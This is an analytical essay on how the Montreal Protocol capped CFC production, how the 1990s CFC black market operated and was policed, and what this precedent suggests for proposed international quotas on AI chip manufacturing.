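# CFC smuggling and the Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure as a precedent for enforcing a quota on AI chip production

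## What did the Montreal Protocol cap, and what would a fab quota cap?

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which states limited and then ended production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the best known of which are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs are cheap, stable and non-flammable, and for half a century manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and aerosol cans. Electronics firms also cleaned circuit boards with one of them. Industrialised countries stopped making CFCs for their own use on 1 January 1996. Smugglers soon met part of the remaining demand, and five states, including Russia, had already announced that they would miss the deadline. The episode has drawn interest outside chemistry because it is a rare case of states capping the output of a valuable industrial good and then having to enforce the cap. Some researchers now propose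 a similar cap on the chips that train and run artificial intelligence.

CFCs do little harm at ground level, but they are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the mechanism in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In the treaty's preamble, reprinted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), governments undertake to control total global emissions, with the final aim of eliminating them. The binding articles, however, do not limit emissions directly. Measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators is impractical,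 so the negotiators capped production and cross-border trade.

### How the cap counts

A state bound by the treaty is a Party, and a chemical on the treaty's lists is a controlled substance. Each Party that makes CFCs has two ceilings, one on production and one on what the treaty calls consumption:

consumption = production + imports − exports

If a country makes 1,000 tonnes in a year, imports 200 and exports 300, its consumption is 1,000 + 200 − 300 = 900 tonnes. "Net supply" would be a closer term, because the figure doesn't measure how much was sprayed, vented or stored.

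A cap on only production or only consumption would leave a gap. With a production cap alone, a country without a CFC plant could import as much as others would sell it. If only consumption were capped, a country could run its plants at full capacity and export everything, because making 1,000 tonnes and exporting 1,000 counts as zero consumption.

Parties calculate these weighted tonnes by multiplying the weight of each substance by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of the damage it does relative to CFC-11. The factor is 1.0 for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the industry's two main CFCs, and 0.8 for CFC-113, so 100 tonnes of CFC-113 count as 80.

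The first schedule required Parties to hold CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989, then cut them to 80 per cent of that level in 1993 and 50 per cent in 1998. Parties replaced it with much steeper schedules at meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows how much each schedule allowed an industrialised country, as a percentage of its 1986 level.

| Year | Schedule of 1987 | Schedule of 1990 | Schedule of 1992 |
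|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

An unusual clause let governments move this fast. Each year, the Meeting of the Parties, the assembly of member states, may "adjust" the cuts for substances already on the lists, and an adjustment binds every Party without new ratification. The Parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The Copenhagen adjustments became binding on 22 September 1993, little more than three months before the 75 per cent cut began. The Parties had used this power at five meetings by the time the Ozone Secretariat published its *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003).

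Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per head a year, known as Article 5 countries after the treaty article that covers them, got more time. They did not have to freeze CFCs until July 1999, at their average for 1995 to 1997. They then had to halve them by 2005, cut them by 85 per cent by 2007 and reach zero on 1 January 2010. For fourteen years, factories in China and India could legally make CFCs for their home markets while factories in Germany could not, and this gap was one source of the black market.

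### From a national cap to a firm's allowance

The Montreal Protocol bound states, so the United States needed a way to apply its limits to the firms that made and imported CFCs. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with allowances, which it gave out free in 1988 to companies that had made or imported CFCs in 1986, in proportion to their business that year. A firm had to use one production allowance and one consumption allowance for each kilogram it made. An importer used only a consumption allowance, and an exporter could claim one back.

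This system applies the treaty's formula through allowances. If the invented country above had used it, its producers would have used consumption allowances for 1,000 tonnes and its importers 200, and its exporters would have recovered 300, for a net total of 900. The regulator only had to issue fewer allowances each year and never had to tell a company what to do with its chemicals. A producer with 10,000 tonnes in the base year held allowances for 2,500 tonnes in 1994 and none in 1996. Firms could also trade allowances, so a company that wanted to leave the business early could sell its remaining share to one that was staying.

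Under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol, a Party may also transfer part of its production limit to another Party, as long as their combined output stays within their combined limits and both notify the secretariat.

### What stayed legal

CFCs could still be traded legally after the limits reached zero. The treaty's definition of production excludes recycled and reused material, and in 1992 the Parties agreed to leave trade in used and recycled CFCs out of the consumption figures. A garage could therefore keep refilling old car air conditioners with recovered gas while supplies lasted. Stocks from before the deadline also remained legal, as did CFCs in finished goods. The definition of a controlled substance excludes chemicals in manufactured products, so importing a refrigerator that contained CFC-12 added nothing to a country's consumption. Plants could also keep making a controlled substance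 if another chemical process used it up entirely as raw material.

Two further exemptions allowed new production for sale. The Parties could approve "essential uses", which had to be necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, and have no acceptable substitute. Asthma inhalers were the main case. The larger exemption was for the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 countries. After 1996 an industrialised Party could still produce up to 15 per cent of its 1986 output each year for them, but it had to export all of it, since its own consumption had to be zero. The reasoning was that developing countries would otherwise build their own plants. In 1999 the Parties agreed to phase out this production too, reaching zero in 2010.

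Because of these exceptions, a customs officer who found a cylinder of CFC-12 after the phase-out began could not tell from the gas alone whether a crime had taken place. That depended on where the gas came from and where it was going, which the officer had to establish from paperwork.

### Trade with states outside the treaty

A cap that binds only members gives producers a reason to move elsewhere, so Article 4 restricted trade with non-Parties. Parties had to ban CFC imports from non-Parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Also from 1993, exports to non-Parties no longer reduced the exporter's consumption figure. The import ban later extended to listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Parties also agreed to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-Parties. The Meeting of the Parties could exempt a non-Party from these bans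 if it found that the country was keeping to the limits and reporting its data.

Under Article 4, a state with no CFC plant had to join the treaty to keep its suppliers. Developing countries that joined also received later deadlines and financial help. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, partly because Article 4 removed the advantage of staying out.

### What a fab quota would limit

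A fab is a plant that makes semiconductor chips. An AI accelerator is a chip designed for training and running AI models, and is usually compared against Nvidia's H100. A fab quota would be a limit, agreed between states, on the number or computing power of AI accelerators that fabs may make in a given period.

A fab quota could limit either the number of chips or their total computing power, a choice like that between counting raw tonnes of CFCs and weighting them by ozone-depleting potential. If states counted chips, makers could stay within the quota while building each chip larger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a unit that would avoid this, the H100-equivalent, defined as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. This unit could weight chips roughly as ozone-depleting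 potential weights CFCs, though a single number fits chips less well because AI performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Their draft treaty puts its hard limit on training. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require prior approval for runs above 10²². The chip rules are meant to make that limit enforceable. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the fabrication of its logic and memory to its installation, and production would stop where such tracking was not feasible.

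The draft sets no cap on output, but its Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". A limit would have to be high enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth, but low enough to prevent a stockpile that would help a state break out of the agreement. The draft gives no figure, and since the council decides by consensus, either government could block a limit. Scher and colleagues also consider a ban on all new AI chips, as a fallback in case monitoring fails and smuggling proves impossible to prevent, but they prefer to let production continue because the chips have so many harmless uses.

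The draft treats non-Parties much as Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol does. Sales of AI chips between Parties would be presumptively approved, and sales to non-Parties presumptively denied. The restriction would reach further up the supply chain than the Protocol's did, because it would also cover the machines that make the chips. The draft's commentary also cites a domestic precedent, Congress's amendment of the Clean Air Act to carry out the Protocol.

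The fuller quota proposal is in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). It would cap the manufacture of "high-performance AI chips", which governments would define by computing density, memory bandwidth or benchmark results. Under an international agreement, countries or blocs would divide production quotas among their domestic manufacturers, and a chipmaker would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. This closely resembles the American allowance system, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as models the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled drugs and OPEC's oil production targets. Regulators would check each batch of silicon wafers against factory output and shipping records. A separate global registry would collect data on production volumes and sales without restricting either.

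Their section on production controls omits a ceiling and a base year, which the negotiators of 1987 had to settle first. As examples of quota-setting governments, it lists the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China, which has its own growing chip industry.

Neither proposal includes a national cap on consumption, which the Montreal Protocol defined as production plus imports minus exports. Whether to cap production or consumption is an important choice for chips because it would affect which governments are responsible for compliance and which are in a position to cheat. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, so a production quota would bind mainly in Taiwan. A consumption cap would bind in the countries that fill data centres, above all the United States.

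Neither scheme is in force, and no production limit appears in the public record of US–China diplomacy up to 21 November 2026. The two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, alongside a channel for reporting incidents. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,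 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Chips came up at the Shenzhen meeting mainly as a grievance. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had issued rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes the rules as a licence requirement for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rules control where chips go but don't limit how many are made, so a fab could double its output without breaking them.

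## Why did a black market in CFCs arise, and how did it work?

The phase-out ended CFC production in industrialised countries long before the machines that used CFCs wore out. In the United States, cars were the largest group of these machines. AP reported in January 1997 that an estimated 80 million American cars built before 1994 still used CFC-12 in their air conditioners. Boroshok puts the number at about 90 million in *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, an article for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and adds that owners had replaced the system in only 5,000 of them by the end of 1995.

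The newer refrigerants did not work in an older car's air conditioner unless a garage refitted it. *The Chilling Effect*, a magazine article by Sheff from about 1997, puts the cost of refitting at up to $1,000. Topping up with legal CFC-12 had cost around $20 a few years earlier and could now cost $200, but a car needed it only every two or three years. At those prices, an owner would have to keep the car for another ten to fifteen years before the conversion paid for itself.

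The government expected these owners to rely on recycled gas and on stocks from before the deadline. Boroshok estimates the American stockpile at 90 to 150 million pounds and sees no national shortage. But larger companies had tied up about 90 per cent of it in long-term contracts, so smaller firms had to compete for the remaining 9 to 15 million pounds, and a small garage could run short of legal CFC-12.

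In Europe, shops, pubs, restaurants and factories used CFCs in their refrigeration equipment. The European Union banned production from 1 January 1995, a year before the United States did, but use stayed legal in both places.

### The tax and the end of legal supply

American prices began to rise well before production stopped, because Congress had put an excise tax on CFCs in 1990. The first rate was $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the CFCs themselves, according to New Rules, an American policy website. According to Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, a 1992 energy law doubled the tax for 1993, then added a dollar in each of the next two years and 45 cents a year after that. An IRS form (1996) confirms the rate for 1996.

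| Year | Tax per pound of CFC-12 | Tax on a 30-pound cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.37 | $41.10 |
| 1991 | $1.37 | $41.10 |
| 1992 | $1.67 | $50.10 |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $100.50 |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $130.50 |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $160.50 |
| 1996 | $5.80 | $174.00 |
| 1997 (scheduled) | $6.25 | $187.50 |

Wholesalers and retailers who already held CFCs paid the difference each January when the rate went up, so nobody could escape an increase by buying early. Gas recovered and recycled inside the United States was exempt.

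Boroshok describes two views of the tax's effect. The first is that it raised prices and so cut CFC use further than the Montreal Protocol required. The second is that it only redirected money. A cap on supply raises the price until demand falls to match it, and producers earn an extra profit on every unit, known as scarcity rent. A tax smaller than that rent leaves the price unchanged and moves part of the rent to the Treasury. A smuggler who sold at the legal price would keep both the unpaid tax and the rent.

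In October 1994, American plants could still make CFCs for the home market, but the tax on CFCs was enough by itself to make smuggling profitable. The tax was more than double the cost of production, according to a retrospective in the trade paper ACHR News. An Environmental Protection Agency official warned buyers at the time to suspect any refrigerant priced below $4.35 a pound, because the tax alone was that much.

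By January 1997, scarcity accounted for much of the price gap. Experts quoted by AP put the price of CFCs at under $2 a pound in India or Mexico, where factories still made them legally, and at $13 to $20 on the American black market. A smuggler who paid that year's tax of $6.25 a pound would still have cleared $4.75 to $11.75 a pound before other expenses, so abolishing the tax would not have ended the trade.

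### The margin on one cylinder

Dealers commonly sold CFC-12 in 30-pound cylinders. At the prices of early 1997, the sums for one cylinder were:

- purchase in India or Mexico: 30 × $2 = $60 at most
- sale in the United States: 30 × $13 = $390, up to 30 × $20 = $600
- gross margin: $330 to $540, or 5.5 to 9 times the outlay

Smugglers had to pay for freight, bribes and middlemen out of that margin, but shipping in bulk made these costs easy to cover. A container held about 18 tons, enough to fill 1,200 such cylinders, so it could gross about $400,000 to $650,000.

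Sheff reports that American repair shops could buy a bootleg 30-pound canister for $400, near the bottom of the range above, and charged motorists as much as $80 a pound, or $2,400 for the whole canister. The garage thus made far more on the canister than the smuggler did. However, garages could also get most of that mark-up on legal gas. One mechanic told Sheff that he had paid $600 for a canister, and if it was the same size, buying contraband saved about $200.

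Margins in Europe were similar. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a London campaign group, reports that in about 1997 the gas cost $2 a kilogram in China and fetched $35 in the European Union when sold as recycled. At those prices, a cylinder of the same size would have cost $27 and sold for $476.

Smuggling also helped to sustain demand for CFCs by holding prices down. The phaseout plan relied on rising prices to push owners into converting their equipment. According to AP, Carol Browner, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, complained that illegal sales were delaying the switch.

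### Three main routes

O'Meara explains in *Europe's illegal trade in ozone-altering substances* that brokers exploited the exception for used CFCs and the freedom to ship new ones through an industrialised country on the way to a developing one.

The first route was to declare new CFCs as recycled. In 1995 a British subsidiary of an American company obtained a licence from the European Commission to import 2,000 tonnes of recycled CFCs from Russia. The Environmental Investigation Agency calls that amount implausible, because Russia was still making new CFCs and nobody there had a reason to collect old ones. Some traders slightly contaminated new gas so that it would test as used. Importers also declared CFC-12 as propane, or as HCFC-22, a replacement refrigerant that was still legal. *It comes and it goes*, an article from about late 1997 in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth,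 describes an Italian seizure of about 30 tonnes that had been shipped from Tunisia as HCFC-22.

A second method was to declare CFCs as cargo in transit through the United States to Latin America or the Caribbean, sell them in Florida, and file false export papers. In the largest Miami case, one shipping company used this method to bring in about 4,000 tons between December 1993 and March 1995, much of it supposedly bound for Curaçao. Sheff calculates that every inhabitant would have received about 55 pounds. According to ACHR News, other importers re-exported cylinders filled with sand and used the export record to bring in more CFCs.

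People also carried small loads over the Mexican border. A man in Matamoros told Sheff that he took CFC-12 across at night by boat and truck, in loads worth $5,000 or $6,000, and sold it to a friend in Houston. He said he had earned $30,000 from six runs in a year. Border police caught a father and son wading the Rio Grande with two cases each. The Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market* (1999) quotes a customs official about a taco stand in Tijuana that sold one-pound cans of CFCs along with the food. Each trip moved little gas, but anybody could make one. The trade shifted towards this border once enforcement in Florida tightened.

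Once the smuggled CFCs were across the border, ordinary auto-parts stores and wholesalers bought them and resold them to repair shops. The shops used them in the air conditioners of motorists who had no way of knowing where the gas came from.

### Source countries and Russia's share

According to AP, American law enforcement officials in January 1997 named Russia, India and China as the primary sources of illegal CFCs and Mexico as the main new entry route. O'Meara also lists Mexican factories as a source. Accounts of the first wave, from about 1994 to 1996, usually name Russia as the largest source. The Environmental Investigation Agency says that most of the illegal CFCs in the early American cases came from Russia through brokers in Europe, some of whom set up in the Estonian port of Tallinn to be near the supply.

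British trade records support this account. *Customs inquiry into secret trade in CFCs* (Schoon, 1995) reported that the European Commission had licensed 500 tonnes of imports from Russia to Britain for 1995, yet British statistics showed 3,800 tonnes arriving in the first six months. Prices also support it, but less strongly. After production stopped, the prices of most CFC refrigerants in Britain stayed flat or rose slowly, while the price of R502, which Russia did not make, rose fast. Smaller initial stocks of R502 could also explain its faster rise.

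Much of the case against Russia came from makers of CFC substitutes, such as ICI, which were losing sales to contraband and wanted governments to act. A British official told Schoon that smuggling probably existed but was "not as big as they make out". The same industry sources said that Russia could make at least 100,000 tonnes a year. Down To Earth cites a United Nations Environment Programme figure of 52,700 tonnes of capacity at seven plants in 1996, about half of it for export, and calls these plants the main source of a smuggling trade of 30,000 tonnes a year. Even if the plants ran at full capacity and every exported tonne was contraband, they could have supplied only about 26,350 tonnes, which is more than half of that trade but not all of it.

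According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, China had overtaken Russia as a source of smuggled CFCs by about 1997. Chinese production had risen from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 tonnes in 1996. One German company imported 650 tonnes of Chinese CFCs over three years and sold them as recycled gas from military stocks. When the agency's investigators posed as buyers, Chinese traders offered them CFCs at about $2 a kilogram, in one case with fake recycling certificates. These offers are good evidence that the trade was open and the CFCs were cheap, but they don't show how large the trade was.

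The evidence on India is thinner. An Indian official told Down To Earth that the reports were rumours. Indian manufacturers said that they sold to licensed dealers abroad and did not track the gas after that, which would be consistent with dealers in the Middle East or the Caribbean diverting it. United Nations experts had found CFC cylinders with faint Hindi markings in East Africa, but the markings show only who first filled a cylinder, and traders in places such as Dubai may have refilled old ones.

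### How much crossed the borders

The best-known American estimates come from Ozone Action, a campaign group in Washington. According to *Holes in the ozone treaty*, a 1995 news report, the group analysed export and import documents and concluded that the black market had exceeded 22,000 tons in 1994 and would reach about 10,000 tons in 1995. American officials gave AP a figure of 20 million pounds for 1996. The main European estimate is from the Dehon Group, a refrigerant distributor with about a third of the European market. The table converts American tons and pounds to metric tonnes.

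| Market and year | Estimate in tonnes | Who made it, and from what |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1994 | over 20,000 | Ozone Action, trade documents |
| United States, 1995 | about 9,000 | Ozone Action, trade documents, forecast before the year ended |
| United States, 1994–95 | 7,500–15,000, CFC-12 only | US authorities |
| United States, 1996 | about 9,000 | US officials |
| Europe, 1995 | 8,000 | Dehon Group, sales minus legal supply |
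| Europe, 1996 | 6,500 | Dehon Group, sales minus legal supply |
| Europe, mid-1990s | 10,000–20,000 a year | industry analysts |

Dehon's method is the only one that an outsider can follow step by step. The company scaled up its own sales to estimate the whole market, then subtracted the known legal sources. Down To Earth reports that sales in 1995 totalled 14,000 tonnes, of which 5,000 came from stocks and 1,000 from recycling, leaving 8,000 tonnes that had to come from smugglers. This method counts contraband from every route, including gas with false labels, but any error in the other figures carries over into the estimate. European firms that had hoarded CFCs before the ban had little reason to disclose it. If they had really drawn 7,000 tonnes from their stocks, the illegal trade would have been 6,000 tonnes, a quarter less.

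Trade documents have the opposite weakness. They record only what shippers declare as CFCs, so investigators can use them to find false recycling claims and transit cargo that never left, but not a cylinder marked as propane or one carried over the Rio Grande at night. Ozone Action's count should therefore have been low, yet its figure for 1994 is the highest American one in the table. The group may have counted some legal shipments, or the official range may be too low. The official range also covers only CFC-12, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, which reports it, does not make clear whether it is a yearly rate or a two-year total. If it is a yearly rate, it includes Ozone Action's average of about 14,500 tonnes, but if it is a two-year total, it is between a quarter and a half of what Ozone Action found.

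The officials did not explain how they arrived at 20 million pounds for 1996. Sheff's figure of 60 million pounds in three years is the same rate, so it is probably not an independent check. The amount is at least plausible, since the one Miami company had brought in about 4,000 tons in sixteen months. It is also more than the share of the legal stockpile that was open to small firms.

Official European counts were much lower than the industry's. CORDIS's *Record low for CFC imports* reports that the European Commission counted less than 200 weighted tonnes entering the whole Union in the first half of 1994. A year later, British statistics showed 3,800 tonnes from Russia alone. The periods differ, and the Commission may have counted only imports it had licensed, which would exclude illegal trade. According to O'Meara, a European group set up to study the problem disbanded in 1996 for lack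 of evidence.

Estimates of the worldwide total are even rougher. Slides from the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Tracing suspicious shipments of ozone-depleting Substances* put the illegal trade of the late 1990s at 40,000 tonnes a year, or 20 per cent of all trade in CFCs. Saoshiro's *Black market CFCs move South* gives about half that volume, 20,000 tons, which it equates to about 20 per cent of world production. For the mid-1990s, the evidence reasonably supports an estimate of roughly 10,000 tonnes a year smuggled into the United States and a similar amount into Europe, though the true figures could be perhaps half as much again or half as large.

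### Legal at the factory, illegal at the border

None of these estimates separates CFCs made lawfully from CFCs made in breach of the producing country's limit. For a production quota, this distinction matters more than the total, because factory inspectors can find only the excess production.

Chinese, Indian and Mexican plants were making CFCs legally because their limits had not yet begun. China could increase its output almost tenfold in a decade, and an inspector at a Chinese plant in 1996 would have found no violation. The offence came later, when a trader falsified the papers or an importer brought the gas in without an allowance. The same was true of some gas made in the European Union. In 1996 a Spanish trade association complained that CFCs made legally in European plants for export to developing countries were appearing on the home market, in disposable bottles meant only for export.

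After the 1996 deadline, Russia had no right to make CFCs for its own market or for other industrialised countries, so O'Meara describes its output as a violation. But the 4,000 tons in the Miami case, which Sheff identifies as Russian, arrived before the deadline. Producing them broke Russia's limit only if its plants had exceeded the reduced ceiling then in force, and the customs records can't show whether they had.

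The smuggled CFCs that were clearly made in breach of a producing country's limit were therefore mostly Russian, from 1996 onwards. They may have made up more than half of the illegal trade in 1996, if Down To Earth is right about the main source. Their share must have fallen as China became the main source, and it was probably less than half across the decade. Jim Vallette, a trade analyst who worked for environmental groups, told AP that the underlying problem was "the ongoing global production of the chemical", most of which the treaty allowed.

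A fab quota would face the same problem if it gave some countries looser limits or left them out. If China stayed outside, a Chinese fab could sell accelerators into a market where the quota had raised the price, without breaking any limit. If every chip-making country accepted a binding limit, any new chips beyond the quota would have to come from a fab that had broken its limit.

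## What did policing the smugglers achieve?

The first large cases of CFC smuggling came to light in Miami, and American prosecutors were the first to bring charges. On 18 January 1995 they announced that a grand jury had indicted two people for bringing in 100 tons of CFC-12. It was the first known prosecution of CFC smugglers under the Clean Air Act, which applied the treaty's limits inside the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* (1994) has the wrong year in its heading. Its serial number begins with 95, and the heading gives the day as a Wednesday, which matches 18 January in 1995.

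### Operation Cool Breeze

In 1995 the government also set up a task force of the Customs Service, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Justice Department and the FBI. Its Miami operation, Cool Breeze, had led to 17 convictions, the seizure of more than a million pounds of CFCs, and the return of $5.4 million from overseas accounts by January 1999, according to The Christian Science Monitor. At early 1997 prices, a smuggler made at least $11 a pound before freight and bribes, so $5.4 million equaled the margin on about 14 containers.

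The campaign went national in January 1997, when Attorney General Janet Reno announced a batch of indictments. AP reported a dozen defendants in four states, while the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice* reported 15 in six cities. One defendant, who ran a California recycling firm, was accused of illegally importing 28 one-ton containers of used refrigerant. He said that his imports met every guideline and that the EPA had failed to answer his petitions on time. Because trade in used CFCs could be legal, cases like his depended on paperwork.

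The longest prison sentence was about five years. The Environmental Investigation Agency gives that figure for the manager of the shipping company in the largest Miami case, and its *Miami vice* mentions a 57-month term for one Cool Breeze smuggler, which is probably the same sentence.

Most defendants got far less. From 1998 to mid-2003, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, 119 defendants across the country pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Courts sentenced them to a combined 76 years in prison and ordered them to pay $40 million in fines and $30 million in restitution. That averages less than eight months in prison and about $590,000 per defendant, though large companies probably account for much of the money. In 2000, marine police caught a man with about 90 cylinders in false compartments on his boat. He faced at most five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according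 to the EPA's *Florida Man Pleads Guilty to CFC Smuggling Charges* (2000).

European courts were slower and milder. A German company that passed off 650 tonnes of Chinese CFCs as recycled military stock was caught only because a Belgian customer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders and had the gas tested, which showed that it was too pure to be recycled. In 2001 the company's director received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000, in what the Environmental Investigation Agency calls the first such case before a court in the European Union. The fine was roughly 1 per cent of the margin on that much gas, which was about $21 million at prices from around 1997.

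### How much of the gas did agents seize?

By January 1997 American agents had seized 1.5 million pounds (680 tonnes) of CFCs. The Los Angeles Times reported that these seizures went back to 1994. Estimates of American smuggling for 1994 to 1996 add up to between 16,500 and 38,000 tonnes, which suggests that agents seized about 2 to 4 per cent of the gas. Officials believed that 20 million pounds had entered in 1996 alone, but dividing the seizures by that figure gives a misleading 7.5 per cent, because it compares several years of seizures with one year of smuggling.

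This is a share of the gas by weight, and a smuggler's chance of being caught could have been quite different. The Miami shipping company alone brought in about 4,000 tons (8 million pounds), more than five times what agents had seized nationwide. Most of its gas must have reached buyers, yet its manager went to prison because investigators could reconstruct the trade from false export papers. The share seized therefore understates the risk for anyone who left a paper trail, though it may overstate the risk for someone with a few cylinders in a truck.

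The risk of losing a load also grows with the number of trips. If agents stop 3 per cent of loads at random, a smuggler who makes six trips has a 17 per cent chance of losing at least one load, and one who makes thirty has a 60 per cent chance.

### When does a shipment pay?

Suppose that a smuggler buys CFCs at cost c per pound and sells them at price s, and that customs officers seize the whole shipment with probability p. On average the smuggler sells only a fraction 1 − p of what he buys, so a shipment pays as long as

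(1 − p)s > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/s

With c at $2 and s at $13, the threshold is 1 − 2/13, or about 85 per cent. At a price of $20 it is 90 per cent. Seizure works like a tax on sales at rate p. Even if customs seized 7.5 per cent, the more generous estimate, the smuggler lost less than a dollar a pound out of a margin of $11. Adding $3 a pound for freight, bribes and middlemen lowers the threshold at the $13 price to 62 per cent. No customs service came near that rate, so seizure alone could not have deterred a smuggler who cared only about average profit.

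A personal penalty changes the sum. Let q be the chance that a shipment leads to a conviction, Q the number of pounds in the shipment, and F the penalty in dollars, including whatever the smuggler would pay to stay out of prison. The condition becomes

(1 − p)s > c + qF/Q

The table applies this to a 36,000-pound container at the same prices, with F assumed to be $2 million. That includes about $590,000 for the average fine and restitution, and $1.4 million for the prison term.

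| Chance of conviction per container | Expected penalty per pound | Seizure rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 85% |
| 5% | $2.78 | 63% |
| 10% | $5.56 | 42% |
| 20% | $11.11 | none |

If the chance of conviction is one in five, the container loses money on average even if customs never seizes anything. The real chance was probably lower, at least at first. There were 119 convictions between 1998 and mid-2003, or about 22 a year. Had smuggling continued at its 1996 rate of twenty million pounds of CFCs a year, or about 550 containers, that would have been one conviction for every 25 containers. At that 4 per cent chance of conviction, the trade would have stayed very profitable.

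But if the trade shrank for some other reason while the number of convictions did not fall, each remaining smuggler faced more risk. At a fifth of the 1996 volume, 22 convictions a year would mean a risk of conviction of about 20 per cent per container, enough to deter smuggling on these assumptions, so the same policing can end a small black market even if it has little effect on a large one.

Shipment size also matters, because F hardly depends on it. The 90 cylinders on the boat held 2,700 pounds, with a margin of about $30,000 at 1997 prices. At a 12 per cent chance of conviction, a $250,000 fine would offset that margin on average, even without any time in prison. A single container had a margin of almost $400,000, more than the maximum fine.

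### Licences for imports and exports

American prosecutors could act only once CFCs had reached the United States, and exporting them was legal in most source countries. In September 1997 the Parties tried to close this gap with the Montreal Amendment, which added Article 4B to the treaty. The article required each Party to set up a licensing system by January 2000 for imports and exports of controlled substances, including used, recycled and reclaimed ones.

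Under a licensing system, a trader must apply for a licence before each import or export. Most countries combine this with a quota on how much each importer may bring in during the year, according to *Enforcement Strategies for Combating the Illegal Trade in HCFCs and Methyl Bromide*, a manual for the United Nations Environment Programme (Grabiel and Comerford, 2013). Customs officers can check a cylinder against the licence, and the exporting country's records can be compared with the importing country's. A shipment without a licence became liable to seizure in both countries.

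The new records sometimes worked as intended. In 2003 the Environmental Investigation Agency told American authorities that traders were filling refrigeration equipment in South Africa with new CFCs, draining it and exporting the gas as recycled. The authorities stopped issuing licences for recycled CFCs from South Africa, which closed that route without any searches.

Licences don't stop smugglers from labelling CFCs as a legal gas, though. In 2005 a Chinese trader told undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency that his export licence was used up, and offered to ship CFC-12 in packaging for a legal substitute instead. The treaty also doesn't require governments to compare their records. Since 2006 they have had a voluntary system, called informal prior informed consent, in which one government asks another whether it has approved a shipment. The agency's *Fakes,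 Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) reports that 112 countries and the European Union use the system and that it has stopped at least 7,000 tonnes of illegal trade in a decade. Most trade still takes place outside it, and participants at a 2025 workshop strongly resisted proposals to make it compulsory.

### Why did CFC smuggling decline?

Grabiel and Comerford report that illegal CFCs made up as much as 15 per cent of world trade in the mid-1990s and that the illegal trade later declined significantly. The Environmental Investigation Agency says the decline began in the late 1990s and credits American prosecutions and new European rules. Grabiel, Comerford and the agency have all worked to promote enforcement, and neither account is based on year-by-year measurements of smuggling. Besides policing and licensing, the ageing of the equipment that used CFCs and the closure of the plants that made them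 could explain the decline.

The change most plausibly due to policing came early, in Miami, where the large importers disappeared soon after the arrests began. But much of the trade moved elsewhere, as the agents knew. "We've taught them if they want to smuggle CFCs to try it someplace else," a Miami customs agent told The Christian Science Monitor in 1999. By then smugglers were using the Canadian border and the rural Texas border, and the newspaper still called CFC-12 one of the Customs Service's most intractable problems.

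Licensing came too late to explain a decline in the 1990s, and after it took effect, smuggling spread to new places. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimates that traders smuggled 880 tonnes into India through Nepal between early 1999 and mid-2000, about 12 per cent of India's annual consumption. India taxed CFC imports at 54 per cent, while Nepal taxed them at 5 per cent. Philippine customs seized 46 tonnes in two raids in 2003, all of it labelled as other refrigerants. Licensing may have limited this second wave, but it didn't prevent it.

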